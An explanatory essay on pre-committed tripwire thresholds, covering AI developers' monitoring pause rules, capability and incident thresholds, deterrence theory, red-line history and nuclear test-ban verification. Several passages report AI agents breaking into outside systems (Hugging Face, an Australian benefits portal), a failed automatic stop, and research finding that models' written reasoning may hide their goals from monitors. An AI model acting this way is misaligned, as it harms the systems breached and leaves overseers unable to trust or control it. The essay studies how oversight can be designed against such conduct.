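# Pre-committed tripwire thresholds for responding to dangerous AI incidents: design and limits

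## What is a tripwire threshold, and why fix a response in advance?

A tripwire threshold is a publicly stated condition that, once met, obliges a named actor to respond in a stated way. In August 2026 OpenAI described one that it uses while training and testing its most capable models. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the company's safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

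States, treaty bodies, health agencies and bank regulators have used such thresholds for decades. Each threshold has five parts: what is measured, the level that counts, who judges that the level has been crossed, who must act, and what they must do. OpenAI's rule has all five, starting with the model's behaviour as the thing measured. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated investigators that check the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get round safeguards. The level is a likely violation, well short of a proven one. Software makes the first judgement and the three teams make the second. The same teams must then pause the run.

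The direction of the default matters at least as much as the 30 minutes. If the teams still know nothing after half an hour, the activity stops, and nobody has to prove a danger first. Disaster relief uses much the same kind of default. *Scaling Up Anticipatory Action in Humanitarian Settings* (2020), from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, describes releasing the money as the "default decision" once a forecast passes the agreed level. CERF (2025), the UN's emergency fund, lists pre-arranged finance as a component of its schemes, along with a trigger (the observable event or measurement that counts as meeting the threshold) and a pre-agreed plan of action.

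Even a pause needs machinery that works. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, on September 20, 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a research model within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

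A lower threshold means fewer misses, where a real danger doesn't trigger the response, but more false alarms, where the response is triggered without a real danger. The drafter also has to decide whether to count near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This choice matters a lot for AI because most of the security incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet caused real-world harm, according to Tom's Hardware, which relayed a report by Axios putting their number in the tens of thousands. Another choice is whether to require attribution, which means establishing what caused an incident and who is responsible. A rule with a half-hour limit could hardly wait for that, and OpenAI's rule doesn't require it. The rule applies if the teams can't rule the alarm out.

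### Red lines, capability thresholds and incident thresholds

People use "tripwire" and "red line" loosely for things that have different purposes. A red line proper is a declared limit on another actor's conduct, backed by a threat, and it exists to deter. The threat can be vague. When Barack Obama called the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line in August 2012, he said that crossing it would change his calculus, and left open what he would do. That is a level without a stated response. (A tripwire force, a small military deployment meant to draw in a larger response if attacked, is one way of making the response harder to avoid.)

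Developers, by contrast, set capability thresholds for themselves. A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that is supposed to trigger safeguards, whether or not harm has occurred. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such abilities tripwire capabilities. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are.

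OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026 show how easily a tripwire response can be confused with a reaction to an incident. The company paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security attributes this to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. Only the Astra evidence concerned a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the large run restarted on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

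In that case OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra was near it and decided when the response could end. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that government, academia and civil society should help determine and oversee risk thresholds, because prominent AI companies have largely defined them while the risks fall on everyone.

An incident threshold is a condition about an actual event, usually set in law. It is meant to alert a third party who would otherwise hear late or never. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites an example from outside AI, a 2024 European Commission regulation with criteria for classifying IT incidents under the EU's digital resilience law for financial firms. One case shows the need for something similar in AI. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian agency for health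 and social payments that OpenAI agents had breached one of its portals, Tom's Hardware reports.

Red lines and incident thresholds serve different purposes, so they need different tests of success. A red line has failed as a deterrent once somebody crosses it. If an incident threshold is never reached, it may be because nothing went wrong, or because the drafters set it too high for any real event to reach.

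### Why decide before the event?

The best-known formal argument for fixing a response in advance comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where society would rather have no houses. Once houses are there, the sensible choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. By making the best choice at every step, the government ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building there, or a credible refusal to protect the houses, would have prevented it.

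The mathematics is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be policy in two successive periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do in them, and S the social objective. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A government that decides afresh in period two takes x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, has a further term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

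When tomorrow's policy affects today's behaviour, deciding afresh gives a worse result than committing in advance, because nothing makes later policymakers count the effect of their choices on what people do now. Kydland and Prescott say that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the entire future.

In the AI case, the equivalent of the house-builders might be companies that put a model into hospitals and banks on the assumption that no regulator will withdraw it once enough depends on it. But the argument applies only when someone forms expectations about the response, as with red lines and rules that bind firms. It gives no reason to pre-commit to a response to a storm, because a storm doesn't form expectations.

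When a hazard does not change in response to policy, the case for fixing a response in advance is that people deliberate slowly and are tempted to wait another day, because a response costs money now and the loss is only possible. According to PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action*, predetermined triggers with funding already secured let aid begin without the usual obstacles to a quick decision early in a crisis.

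Competition also puts pressure on developers. In an interview carried in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the leading developers as locked in a race. She said all of them will say they want to do it the right way, but questioned whether the public can trust them to when there is "a competitor breathing down their neck". Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI has since said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and has called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing are not put at a disadvantage.

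One company's promise does not remove that pressure, but it can make it easier to see when the company gives way. For this reason, Kydland and Prescott prefer rules simple enough that any deviation is obvious. Anthropic's waiting period comes close to such a rule. Business Standard reports from the company's announcement of November 30, 2026 that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The 14 days are easy to check, but it is harder to check whether a model "advances the frontier."

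### A worked example

Suppose a response costs $50 million whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss of $1 billion if it is. Waiting costs, on average, $1 billion times the probability that the danger is real. The two costs are equal when that probability is 5 per cent, and above that acting is cheaper.

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. In *Predictability and economic value* (ECMWF), Richardson gives the general rule that it is worth acting when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. The ratios he collects from practice are low, at 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, so acting on a small chance is ordinary prudence in those trades.

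Suppose the cost feels four times larger to the people on duty (an invented factor), as if it were $200 million. They will then wait until the probability reaches 20 per cent.

| Probability that the danger is real | Average loss from waiting | Cost of acting | Gain from acting | Without a commitment | With a 5 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20m | $50m | −$30m | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | $50m | $50m | 0 | Wait | Break-even |
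| 10% | $100m | $50m | $50m | Wait | Act |
| 15% | $150m | $50m | $100m | Wait | Act |
| 25% | $250m | $50m | $200m | Act | Act |

The commitment changes the decision only when the probability of disaster is between 5 and 20 per cent. If a hundred alerts each carry a 10 per cent probability, responding to all of them under the rule costs $5 billion and averts about ten disasters, which would have cost $10 billion. Without the rule, nobody responds and the $10 billion is lost. The rule saves a net $5 billion, but about ninety of the hundred responses are false alarms, and each of those will look afterwards like a waste of $50 million.

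All of this depends on the 5 per cent threshold being right. The planners may have left out the costs of broken contracts and falling behind competitors, and the people who felt the cost was $200 million may have been correct. In that case, the threshold should have been 20 per cent, and the same hundred responses cost $20 billion to avert an expected $10 billion in losses. The probabilities can be wrong too. If the true probability is 1 per cent when alerts show 10 per cent, each response spends $50 million to avert an expected loss of $10 million. The harm is harder to notice when the threshold is too high. If the true loss is $5 billion, responding is worthwhile from 1 per cent, but under a 5 per cent rule everyone still waits at 3 per cent, where waiting costs $150 million on average.

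Richardson warns that an arbitrary threshold can substantially reduce the benefit of a forecast. He proposes recalibrating biased probabilities, which a weather service can do because it has a long record of forecasts and outcomes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. His basic model also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average long-run expense, which is a strange assumption for a loss that might happen only once.

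A company could also wait for 20 per cent without any failure of nerve. If it expects to bear only a quarter of the $1 billion loss, with the rest falling on strangers, it will compare $50 million with $250 million, and it would not choose 5 per cent in advance either. Pre-commitment helps people who would later depart from their own better judgement, but when the losses fall on others, somebody else has to set the level.

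### Why leave room for judgement?

The ninety false alarms are a problem even when the arithmetic supports them, because people stop heeding warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add this effect to the cost-loss model by having compliance fall as false alarms become more common. Their simplest version assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally frequent and that compliance equals the warning threshold, so warnings issued at 30 per cent get 30 per cent compliance. The best threshold is about 58 per cent when the response costs much less than the loss, and almost the same at the example's 5 per cent cost-loss ratio.

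That startling jump depends on the assumptions. For rare events and very impatient users, raising the threshold cut the calculated expected costs by less than 5 per cent. The analysis was also meant for public warnings, which anyone may ignore. A binding threshold is supposed to remove that option, but those who wrote it can usually rewrite it, and a long run of costly false alarms would give them a reason to do so.

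Unforeseen events are harder to deal with. The Carnegie Endowment's primer argues for if-then commitments but concedes that the risks now under study may turn out not to be the important ones. It also considers the approach a poor fit for harms that build up over many smaller incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than a prior commitment.

People can also exploit a public rule. A developer who knows the test can aim to score just below the threshold, and a rival who knows the trigger might set it off on purpose to force a pause. The AI system itself may also be hard to monitor reliably. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic scientists, which found that this reasoning did not always accurately reflect a model's goals.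 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

Drafters often respond to these worries by adding exceptions. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests that early voluntary commitments could lapse if a developer outside the scheme comes close to building more capable models, but this would release developers from their commitments when pressure from rivals is greatest. Kydland and Prescott would make rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". That approach works for tax rates and the money supply, but a tripwire threshold for dangerous incidents applies mainly in emergencies. An exception for emergencies could therefore cancel the commitment, unless someone other than the party bound by it decides when the exception applies.

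## Do publicly declared thresholds deter adversaries and bind those who declare them?

An emergency exception restores the choice that a commitment is meant to remove. The economist Thomas Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he noticed in graduate school that people can sometimes hold back an opponent by binding themselves. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he wrote that "to burn bridges behind one may suffice to undo an opponent".

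His illustration is a house sale. A buyer would go up to $20,000 but hopes to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is the limit achieves nothing, since any buyer would say so. Suppose the buyer instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can see that he will walk away. This fails if the seller never hears of the bet, or if the third party is a friend who would let the buyer off.

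A threat of war is hard to make believable because carrying it out hurts whoever made it. Schelling remarks in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that nobody imagined Churchill rechecking the calculations before he said the British would fight on the beaches, since people expect a country to defend itself. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, however, was a matter of policy, which a government can reconsider.

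Whether a threat of this kind works depends on two comparisons, one for each side. Call the leader's cost of going to war W, and the cost of doing nothing after an attack B. The leader will fight only if B is greater than W. The attacker gains G if nobody responds, loses L if somebody does, and puts the chance of a response at p. Attacking pays when

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G/(G + L).

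An attacker that stands to lose four times what it could gain will hold off once the chance of a response reaches one in five. If it stands to lose 99 times the possible gain, as it might in a nuclear war, a chance of one in a hundred is enough.

Declaring a threshold in public is one way to raise B, because voters may punish a leader who makes a threat and backs down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. A 2007 experiment by Michael Tomz showed that audience costs exist, but Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that he did not compare them with the political penalty for going to war. If voters dislike going to war more than backing down, W is still greater than B and the threat does not bind the leader. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome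 of a crisis, including war.

Public promises can also bind leaders to inaction. If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish a leader who enters a war after promising to stay out. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this with a survey experiment.

### The logic of a tripwire force

A tripwire force raises B by putting soldiers' lives at risk. The best-known example is West Berlin, where about 12,000 Allied troops, some 7,000 of them American, were stationed deep inside East Germany with no hope of holding the city against the Red Army. Schelling's account of what they could do begins "Bluntly, they can die", as quoted in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018).

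Because the troops stand in the way, an attacker cannot take the city without killing or capturing some of them. Their deaths make doing nothing worse for the leader, who would face public anger and demands for revenge at home and damage to the country's reputation abroad. Once doing nothing is worse than war, even a leader who would privately have let the city go will fight. The attacker foresees this and does not attack. Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible Commitments* compare American troops in Europe to plate glass that the Soviets would have had to break to invade, and argue that the United States would then have had to fight "even if it cared little for Europe itself".

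Compared with a written rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit, a tripwire force has a trigger that nobody can overlook but no stated response. It relies on a guess about how voters and ministers will feel after an attack.

### Do small deployments deter?

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that the guess is too hopeful, because soldiers' deaths do not always produce a demand for war. German submarine attacks on two American destroyers in October 1941 killed 126 men, but Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States withdrew its troops after the losses in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. An attacker can also raise W through a fait accompli, in which it conquers quickly and digs in, so that the defender must either accept the loss or fight a much harder war to reverse it.

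Their best evidence comes from Korea, where Soviet records preserve the attackers' discussions. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans counted between 500 and 2,400 Americans. In April 1950 Stalin agreed, on the understanding that the war would be over before the Americans could do much about it. North Korea invaded on June 25.

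The timing fits, though Reiter and Poast accept that it does not prove the withdrawal caused the invasion. The Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China between Stalin's refusal and his consent. Korea is also weak evidence against tripwires, because a few hundred military instructors are very different from a garrison placed in the invader's path, and the United States did fight, within days. Stalin kept worrying about American intervention but bet that it would come too late, so the case supports the argument about speed more than the claim that leaders disregard the deaths of their troops.

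In 1914, Germany's generals planned to reach Paris through Belgium before Russia could mobilise, and they already assumed that Britain would enter the war. A token British force in Belgium would only have guaranteed what they expected. A force large enough to hold up the advance at the fortress city of Liège might have ruined the plan, which depended on speed. This counterfactual holds only if the generals' expectations mattered more than those of the civilian government. But it illustrates why a tripwire cannot deter an opponent that already expects the response and has decided to act anyway.

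Berlin is regarded as the great success of tripwire deterrence, but Reiter and Poast conclude that there was no attack for the garrison to deter, because Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to seize the western half of the city by force. Deterrence could also explain the lack of a plan, since a government convinced that an invasion meant war with the United States had no reason to plan one.

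In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) argues that a small force ties the defender's hands through nationalism, which Slack takes to operate in every country and be understood by all, but that the signal is credible only if the defender can send a second wave of troops once the war has begun. This position is closer to Reiter and Poast's than their conclusions suggest, since neither side believes that soldiers' deaths deter an attacker who has nothing further to fear. Slack thinks the prospect of reinforcements is enough to persuade an attacker that it will not keep the territory, while Reiter and Poast want enough troops in place from the start to prevent a quick victory.

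Reiter has since disputed the other half of Schelling's argument, that governments want to bind themselves. In a book published in 2025, he argues that the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations did not send small contingents to Europe to act as tripwires. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, when American officials saw that soldiers' deaths might drag them into a war they didn't want, they took steps to make such deaths less likely. This is troubling for anyone designing a tripwire threshold, because a party that fears its own commitment can evade it without breaking it by making sure the trigger never fires. An AI developer could do this by dropping the test most likely to force a pause.

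### What surveys find about attacks on troops

The guess about public feeling can be tested. For the Good Authority article, Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave gave five pairs of scenarios to each of 1,200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each scenario, one country attacked another. Ward and Musgrave varied 15 features of the scenarios at random to estimate how each one affected support for American intervention.

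| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the country attacked | No US troops | +3 |
| A few thousand US troops there | No US troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the United States | No treaty | +5 |
| UN Security Council approval | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
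| Success unlikely | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The small force raised support as much as the large one, as Schelling would have predicted, but neither raised it much. Expecting a bloody war reduced support more than five times as much as the presence of troops increased it.

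In these scenarios, however, nobody had attacked the American troops, so the experiment left out the step the theory depends on. Musgrave and Ward included such attacks in two experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on troops overseas raised Americans' support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern looked more like a wish for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), they conclude that the effect is at best "far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

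In July 2024, the polling organisation NORC asked 2,000 members of the public and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on an American aircraft carrier near an ally's coast, according to an article on Eric Vandenbroeck's website. Half read that 250 sailors had died and half that nobody had. Support for a counterstrike was 57 per cent with the deaths and 51 per cent without. If each half included about 1,000 members of the public, sampling error alone means the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

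Respondents in this survey cited reputation more often than revenge, the reverse of what Musgrave and Ward found. The scenarios differ, and people asked for their reasons may give the more respectable one. The survey also had no version in which China attacked only the ally. Some of the 51 per cent may have wanted to strike back because the ship was American. If so, the tripwire effect is larger than six points, and most of it is unrelated to deaths.

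The public can also support retaliation without supporting a war. In June 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the pollster Ipsos found that a narrow majority of Americans favoured airstrikes if Iran escalated against US forces, but few favoured sending troops to overthrow its government.

None of these experiments measures deterrence, which depends on what the attacker believes. Even a small chance of a response is enough to deter an attacker facing nuclear war, and an alliance treaty may already create that chance. An attacker that expects a quick conquest is unlikely to be deterred by a six-point difference in an opinion poll. The tripwire itself therefore makes the difference in only a fairly narrow range of cases.

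### Acting just below the line

Slack concedes that tripwires do nothing about actions that fall below them, and that determined attackers will turn to methods that do not trigger them. Dan Altman (2015) builds his theory around this problem in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*. He describes a crisis as a contest between one state that draws lines and another that looks for gaps in them. The challenger takes territory where the line is unclear, rather than demanding it under threat of war, and leaves the other side to decide whether to fire the first shot.

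Altman collected data on every such land grab since 1918. States have gained territory this way far more often than by frightening a rival into handing it over. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. That share alone doesn't show that challengers prefer gray areas, since countries are also most likely to have a claim worth pressing where borders are unclear. But Altman also found that taking a gray area is a more effective way to gain territory without provoking a war, which gives challengers a reason to prefer one.

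In the Berlin blockade, one of his two case studies, each side tried to leave the other with the choice of whether to use force first. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes into the western half of the city. It did not attack the garrison, so the tripwire was not triggered even as the city ran short of food and coal. The Western governments could have sent an armed convoy, but it would have had to shoot its way through. They flew supplies in instead, and the Soviets could then stop the traffic only by firing on aircraft.

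Argentina went further in the Falkland Islands in 1982, ordering its invasion force to overcome the small British garrison without inflicting British casualties. The initial landing caused none, but Britain still sent a fleet and retook the islands. The Argentine government had carefully avoided the trigger but misjudged the response, which did not depend on British casualties.

Developers could get around AI rules in similar ways. A developer under a rule worded like Anthropic's 14-day wait could train a series of models, each a modest advance on the last, and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. A developer could also present a regulator with a fait accompli by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

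### Clear demands and vague consequences

A red line can be vague about what it forbids or about what will happen if it is crossed. A vague demand creates gray areas, but vagueness about the consequence can help the declarer, who keeps some choice over the response and avoids having to carry out a threat that no longer makes sense. In a later study of the eleven red lines of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Altman found that declarers often do best by combining a clear demand with an unspecified consequence.

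John F. Kennedy's statement of September 4, 1962 listed what the United States would not accept in Cuba, including Soviet offensive missiles, but did not specify a response, saying only that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise". Kennedy read it aloud to the Soviet foreign minister on October 18, two days after learning that the missiles were already there. On October 22 he instead specified the response, declaring that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere would count as a Soviet attack on the United States and require "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". This settled in advance that the United States would hold the Soviet Union responsible, regardless of who in Cuba launched the missile. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, which reprints Schelling's discussion of the speech, places it less than six months after Kennedy's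 defence secretary had explained a strategy of controlled and flexible response.

Altman finds some support for the pairing in data on economic sanctions threatened between 1971 and 2000. Of those threats, 74 per cent were specific about demands and 47 per cent about consequences, and those with specific demands succeeded more often. He calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because governments may be specific when they want something small, and small demands are easier to meet.

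Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty is the most famous example of a fairly clear trigger paired with an open-ended response. An armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, though the trigger is less clear for cyberattacks. Each member must then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", which could mean anything from sending an army to sending relief supplies. American negotiators wanted that latitude, and troops were stationed in Europe partly to make up for it.

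A state trying to deter another state may be wise to leave the consequence of crossing a threshold unspecified. Such vagueness is a poor choice in a promise about one's own conduct, because the party that has to act would also like to do less. If an AI developer says only that it will take appropriate measures when a model crosses a threshold, it can still choose the least demanding ones.

Altman's study also revises the common belief that a state must punish every violation or lose its credibility. He argues that a violator fears retaliation right after crossing a line, even if it weighed that risk beforehand. During this period, which he calls a window of credibility, the declarer can offer restraint in exchange for a concession, but it has to act quickly because the fear fades as days pass without retaliation. In October 1962, Kennedy neither bombed the missile sites in Cuba nor invaded.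 While Khrushchev still thought he might, the two reached a settlement. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade and quietly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

Another of Kennedy's lines achieved less. The September statement had also ruled out an organised Soviet combat force in Cuba, where the Soviet Union had as many as 41,000 troops. Most of them eventually left, but Altman attributes this more to Moscow's worsening relations with Fidel Castro than to American threats. All eleven lines come from one crisis, in which both leaders feared nuclear war. Altman suggests that such fear may make leaders slower to enforce a line and more careful in wording it.

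### Syria, 2012 and 2013

Barack Obama's red line of August 2012 was vague about both the demand and the response. It covered "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", without specifying an amount. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Bashar al-Assad's government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale several times, and estimated that 100 to 150 people had died. In response, it promised military support for the opposition.

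On August 21, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. A White House assessment published nine days later put the death toll at 1,429, which met the threshold under any reading of the phrase. Obama prepared to strike. The British parliament voted on August 29 against taking part, and on August 31 Obama announced that he had decided on military action but would first ask Congress to approve it. Polls showed that more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, and it was far from clear that Congress would agree.

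On September 9, a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that he wasn't about to do it. Russia took up the idea the same day. By September 14 the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan, and Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The United States never carried out the strike, and the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared left the country in June 2014.

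Critics say Obama's failure to enforce his red line damaged American credibility well beyond Syria. In March 2014 Senator John McCain blamed a "feckless" foreign policy for the crisis in Ukraine, and a former national security adviser to Obama later called the Syria decisions a colossal mistake. The evidence for a link to Ukraine is mostly timing. Russia had already invaded Georgia in 2008, before Obama took office. Political scientists also still disagree about whether governments judge a threat by the past behavior of the country making it or by the power and interests at stake in the current case.

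On the other reading, the threat achieved what bombing could not have. Airstrikes are a poor way to destroy a chemical arsenal, and Assad gave up a very large one without being attacked because he and his Russian allies thought a strike was likely. This closely fits Altman's window of credibility. Obama got the stockpile in exchange for giving up an attack he had not yet made and might not have been able to make.

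The two readings are partly compatible because they concern different periods. Altman separates credibility within a crisis from reputation, which is what others come to believe over the longer term. American credibility in the three weeks after Ghouta was evidently high enough to bring Syria into the treaty. It is harder to tell whether the episode then lowered America's reputation. The red line had already failed as a deterrent on August 21, and it did not bind Obama either. He faced the situation Trager and Vavreck had worried about, in which war looked more politically damaging at home than backing down.

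The disarmament deal was incomplete too. International inspectors never confirmed that Syria had declared everything, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Donald Trump, who had drawn no red line, responded within days by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Assad's forces had meanwhile turned to chlorine. Using it as a weapon is illegal, but it also purifies water, so the treaty lets countries keep it. Most of the chlorine attacks killed few people or none, and for years none brought an American strike.

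## How can a treaty threshold be checked when measurement is uncertain?

A numerical threshold avoids the vagueness of Obama's "whole bunch" of chemical weapons, but somebody has to measure against it, and every measurement has some error. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country was to check the other's tests mainly with seismometers, many of them thousands of kilometres from the explosion.

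### Why 150 kilotons?

The Soviet weapons ministries first wanted a sliding scale that would allow one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. Timerbaev (2007), who served on the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that it dropped the idea because the Americans would not discuss figures and because such a complex scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow was ready to accept. The difficulty of checking compliance therefore helped lead to a single limit.

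Measurement uncertainty seems to have had less to do with the choice of 150 kilotons as the limit. Timerbaev was not in the room when the leaders chose it, but a former deputy of Henry Kissinger told him the story ten years later. The American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then had Nixon propose 150 at the summit. Brezhnev accepted. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen.

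American records also show resistance to a low limit. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger set 100 kilotons as the lowest acceptable limit and asked for a plan to finish all essential larger tests by January 1976. General Ernest Graves, who worked on the negotiations, remembered an early proposal of 50 kilotons, which the weapons laboratories thought would hinder improvements to their designs. By then both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, so they could accept a limit of 150 kilotons. None of these accounts describes that limit as derived from a level at which testing becomes dangerous.

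### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which pass through the earth by compressing it, much as sound passes through air. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how seismologists get from the waves to the yield. They first compute a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + B,

where A is the height of the wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. They then find the yield Y, in kilotons, from

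m = a + b log Y + c,

where a and b come from explosions of known yield and c is a correction for the test site.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The American values of a and b for P waves were secret, but the study gives a formula for Lg waves, which travel through the earth's crust. In that formula, doubling the yield from 150 to 300 kilotons raises the magnitude only from 6.00 to 6.22.

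The bigger difficulty was c. American seismologists had worked out the relationship from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and possibly part molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so the same explosion measures about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units larger there. If P-wave magnitude rises with yield at about the rate in the Lg formula, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would look like one of more than 400 kilotons without a correction of 0.35.

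Seismologists had good evidence that the difference was real. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock, and explosions in North America produced weaker P waves than explosions in Eurasia with equally strong surface waves. Heat flow measurements also suggested that there was hot rock under the western United States. But the size of the correction remained an estimate, and the argument about Soviet cheating came to depend on that estimate.

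### What a factor of two means

American officials commonly described their estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that doubling and halving the estimate would give a range containing the true yield 95 times in 100. Suppose the errors are lognormal, so that the logarithm of the reading follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true yield. On a bell curve, 95 per cent of readings fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354. The chance that a test of true yield Y reads below some level L is then

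Φ( ln(L/Y) / 0.354 ),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given point.

A legal test at exactly 150 kilotons has an even chance of producing a reading above 150 and looking like a violation. A test at 200 kilotons has a 21 per cent chance of producing a reading below the limit, since ln(150/200) is −0.288, which is 0.81 standard deviations below the centre.

The obvious remedy is a margin of tolerance. The Office of Technology Assessment compares it to the way police enforce a speed limit of 55 miles an hour: they ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but write a ticket above 65. By that standard, a reading would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely. The table shows how different margins affect a single test.

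| Accuracy of the estimate | Reading that leads to an accusation | False alarm: test at 150 kt | Miss: test at 200 kt | Miss: test at 300 kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 150 kt | 50% | 21% | 2.5% |
| Factor of 2 | 185 kt | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| Factor of 2 | 225 kt | 13% | 63% | 21% |
| Factor of 2 | 300 kt | 2.5% | 87% | 50% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 150 kt | 50% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 185 kt | 6% | 28% | under 0.1% |
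| Factor of 1.3 | 225 kt | 0.1% | 81% | 2% |

Raising the level from 150 to 185 kilotons cuts false alarms nearly in half but doubles the missed tests at 200 kilotons. With a factor-of-two error, no level keeps both acceptably low, and only better measurement reduces both at once.

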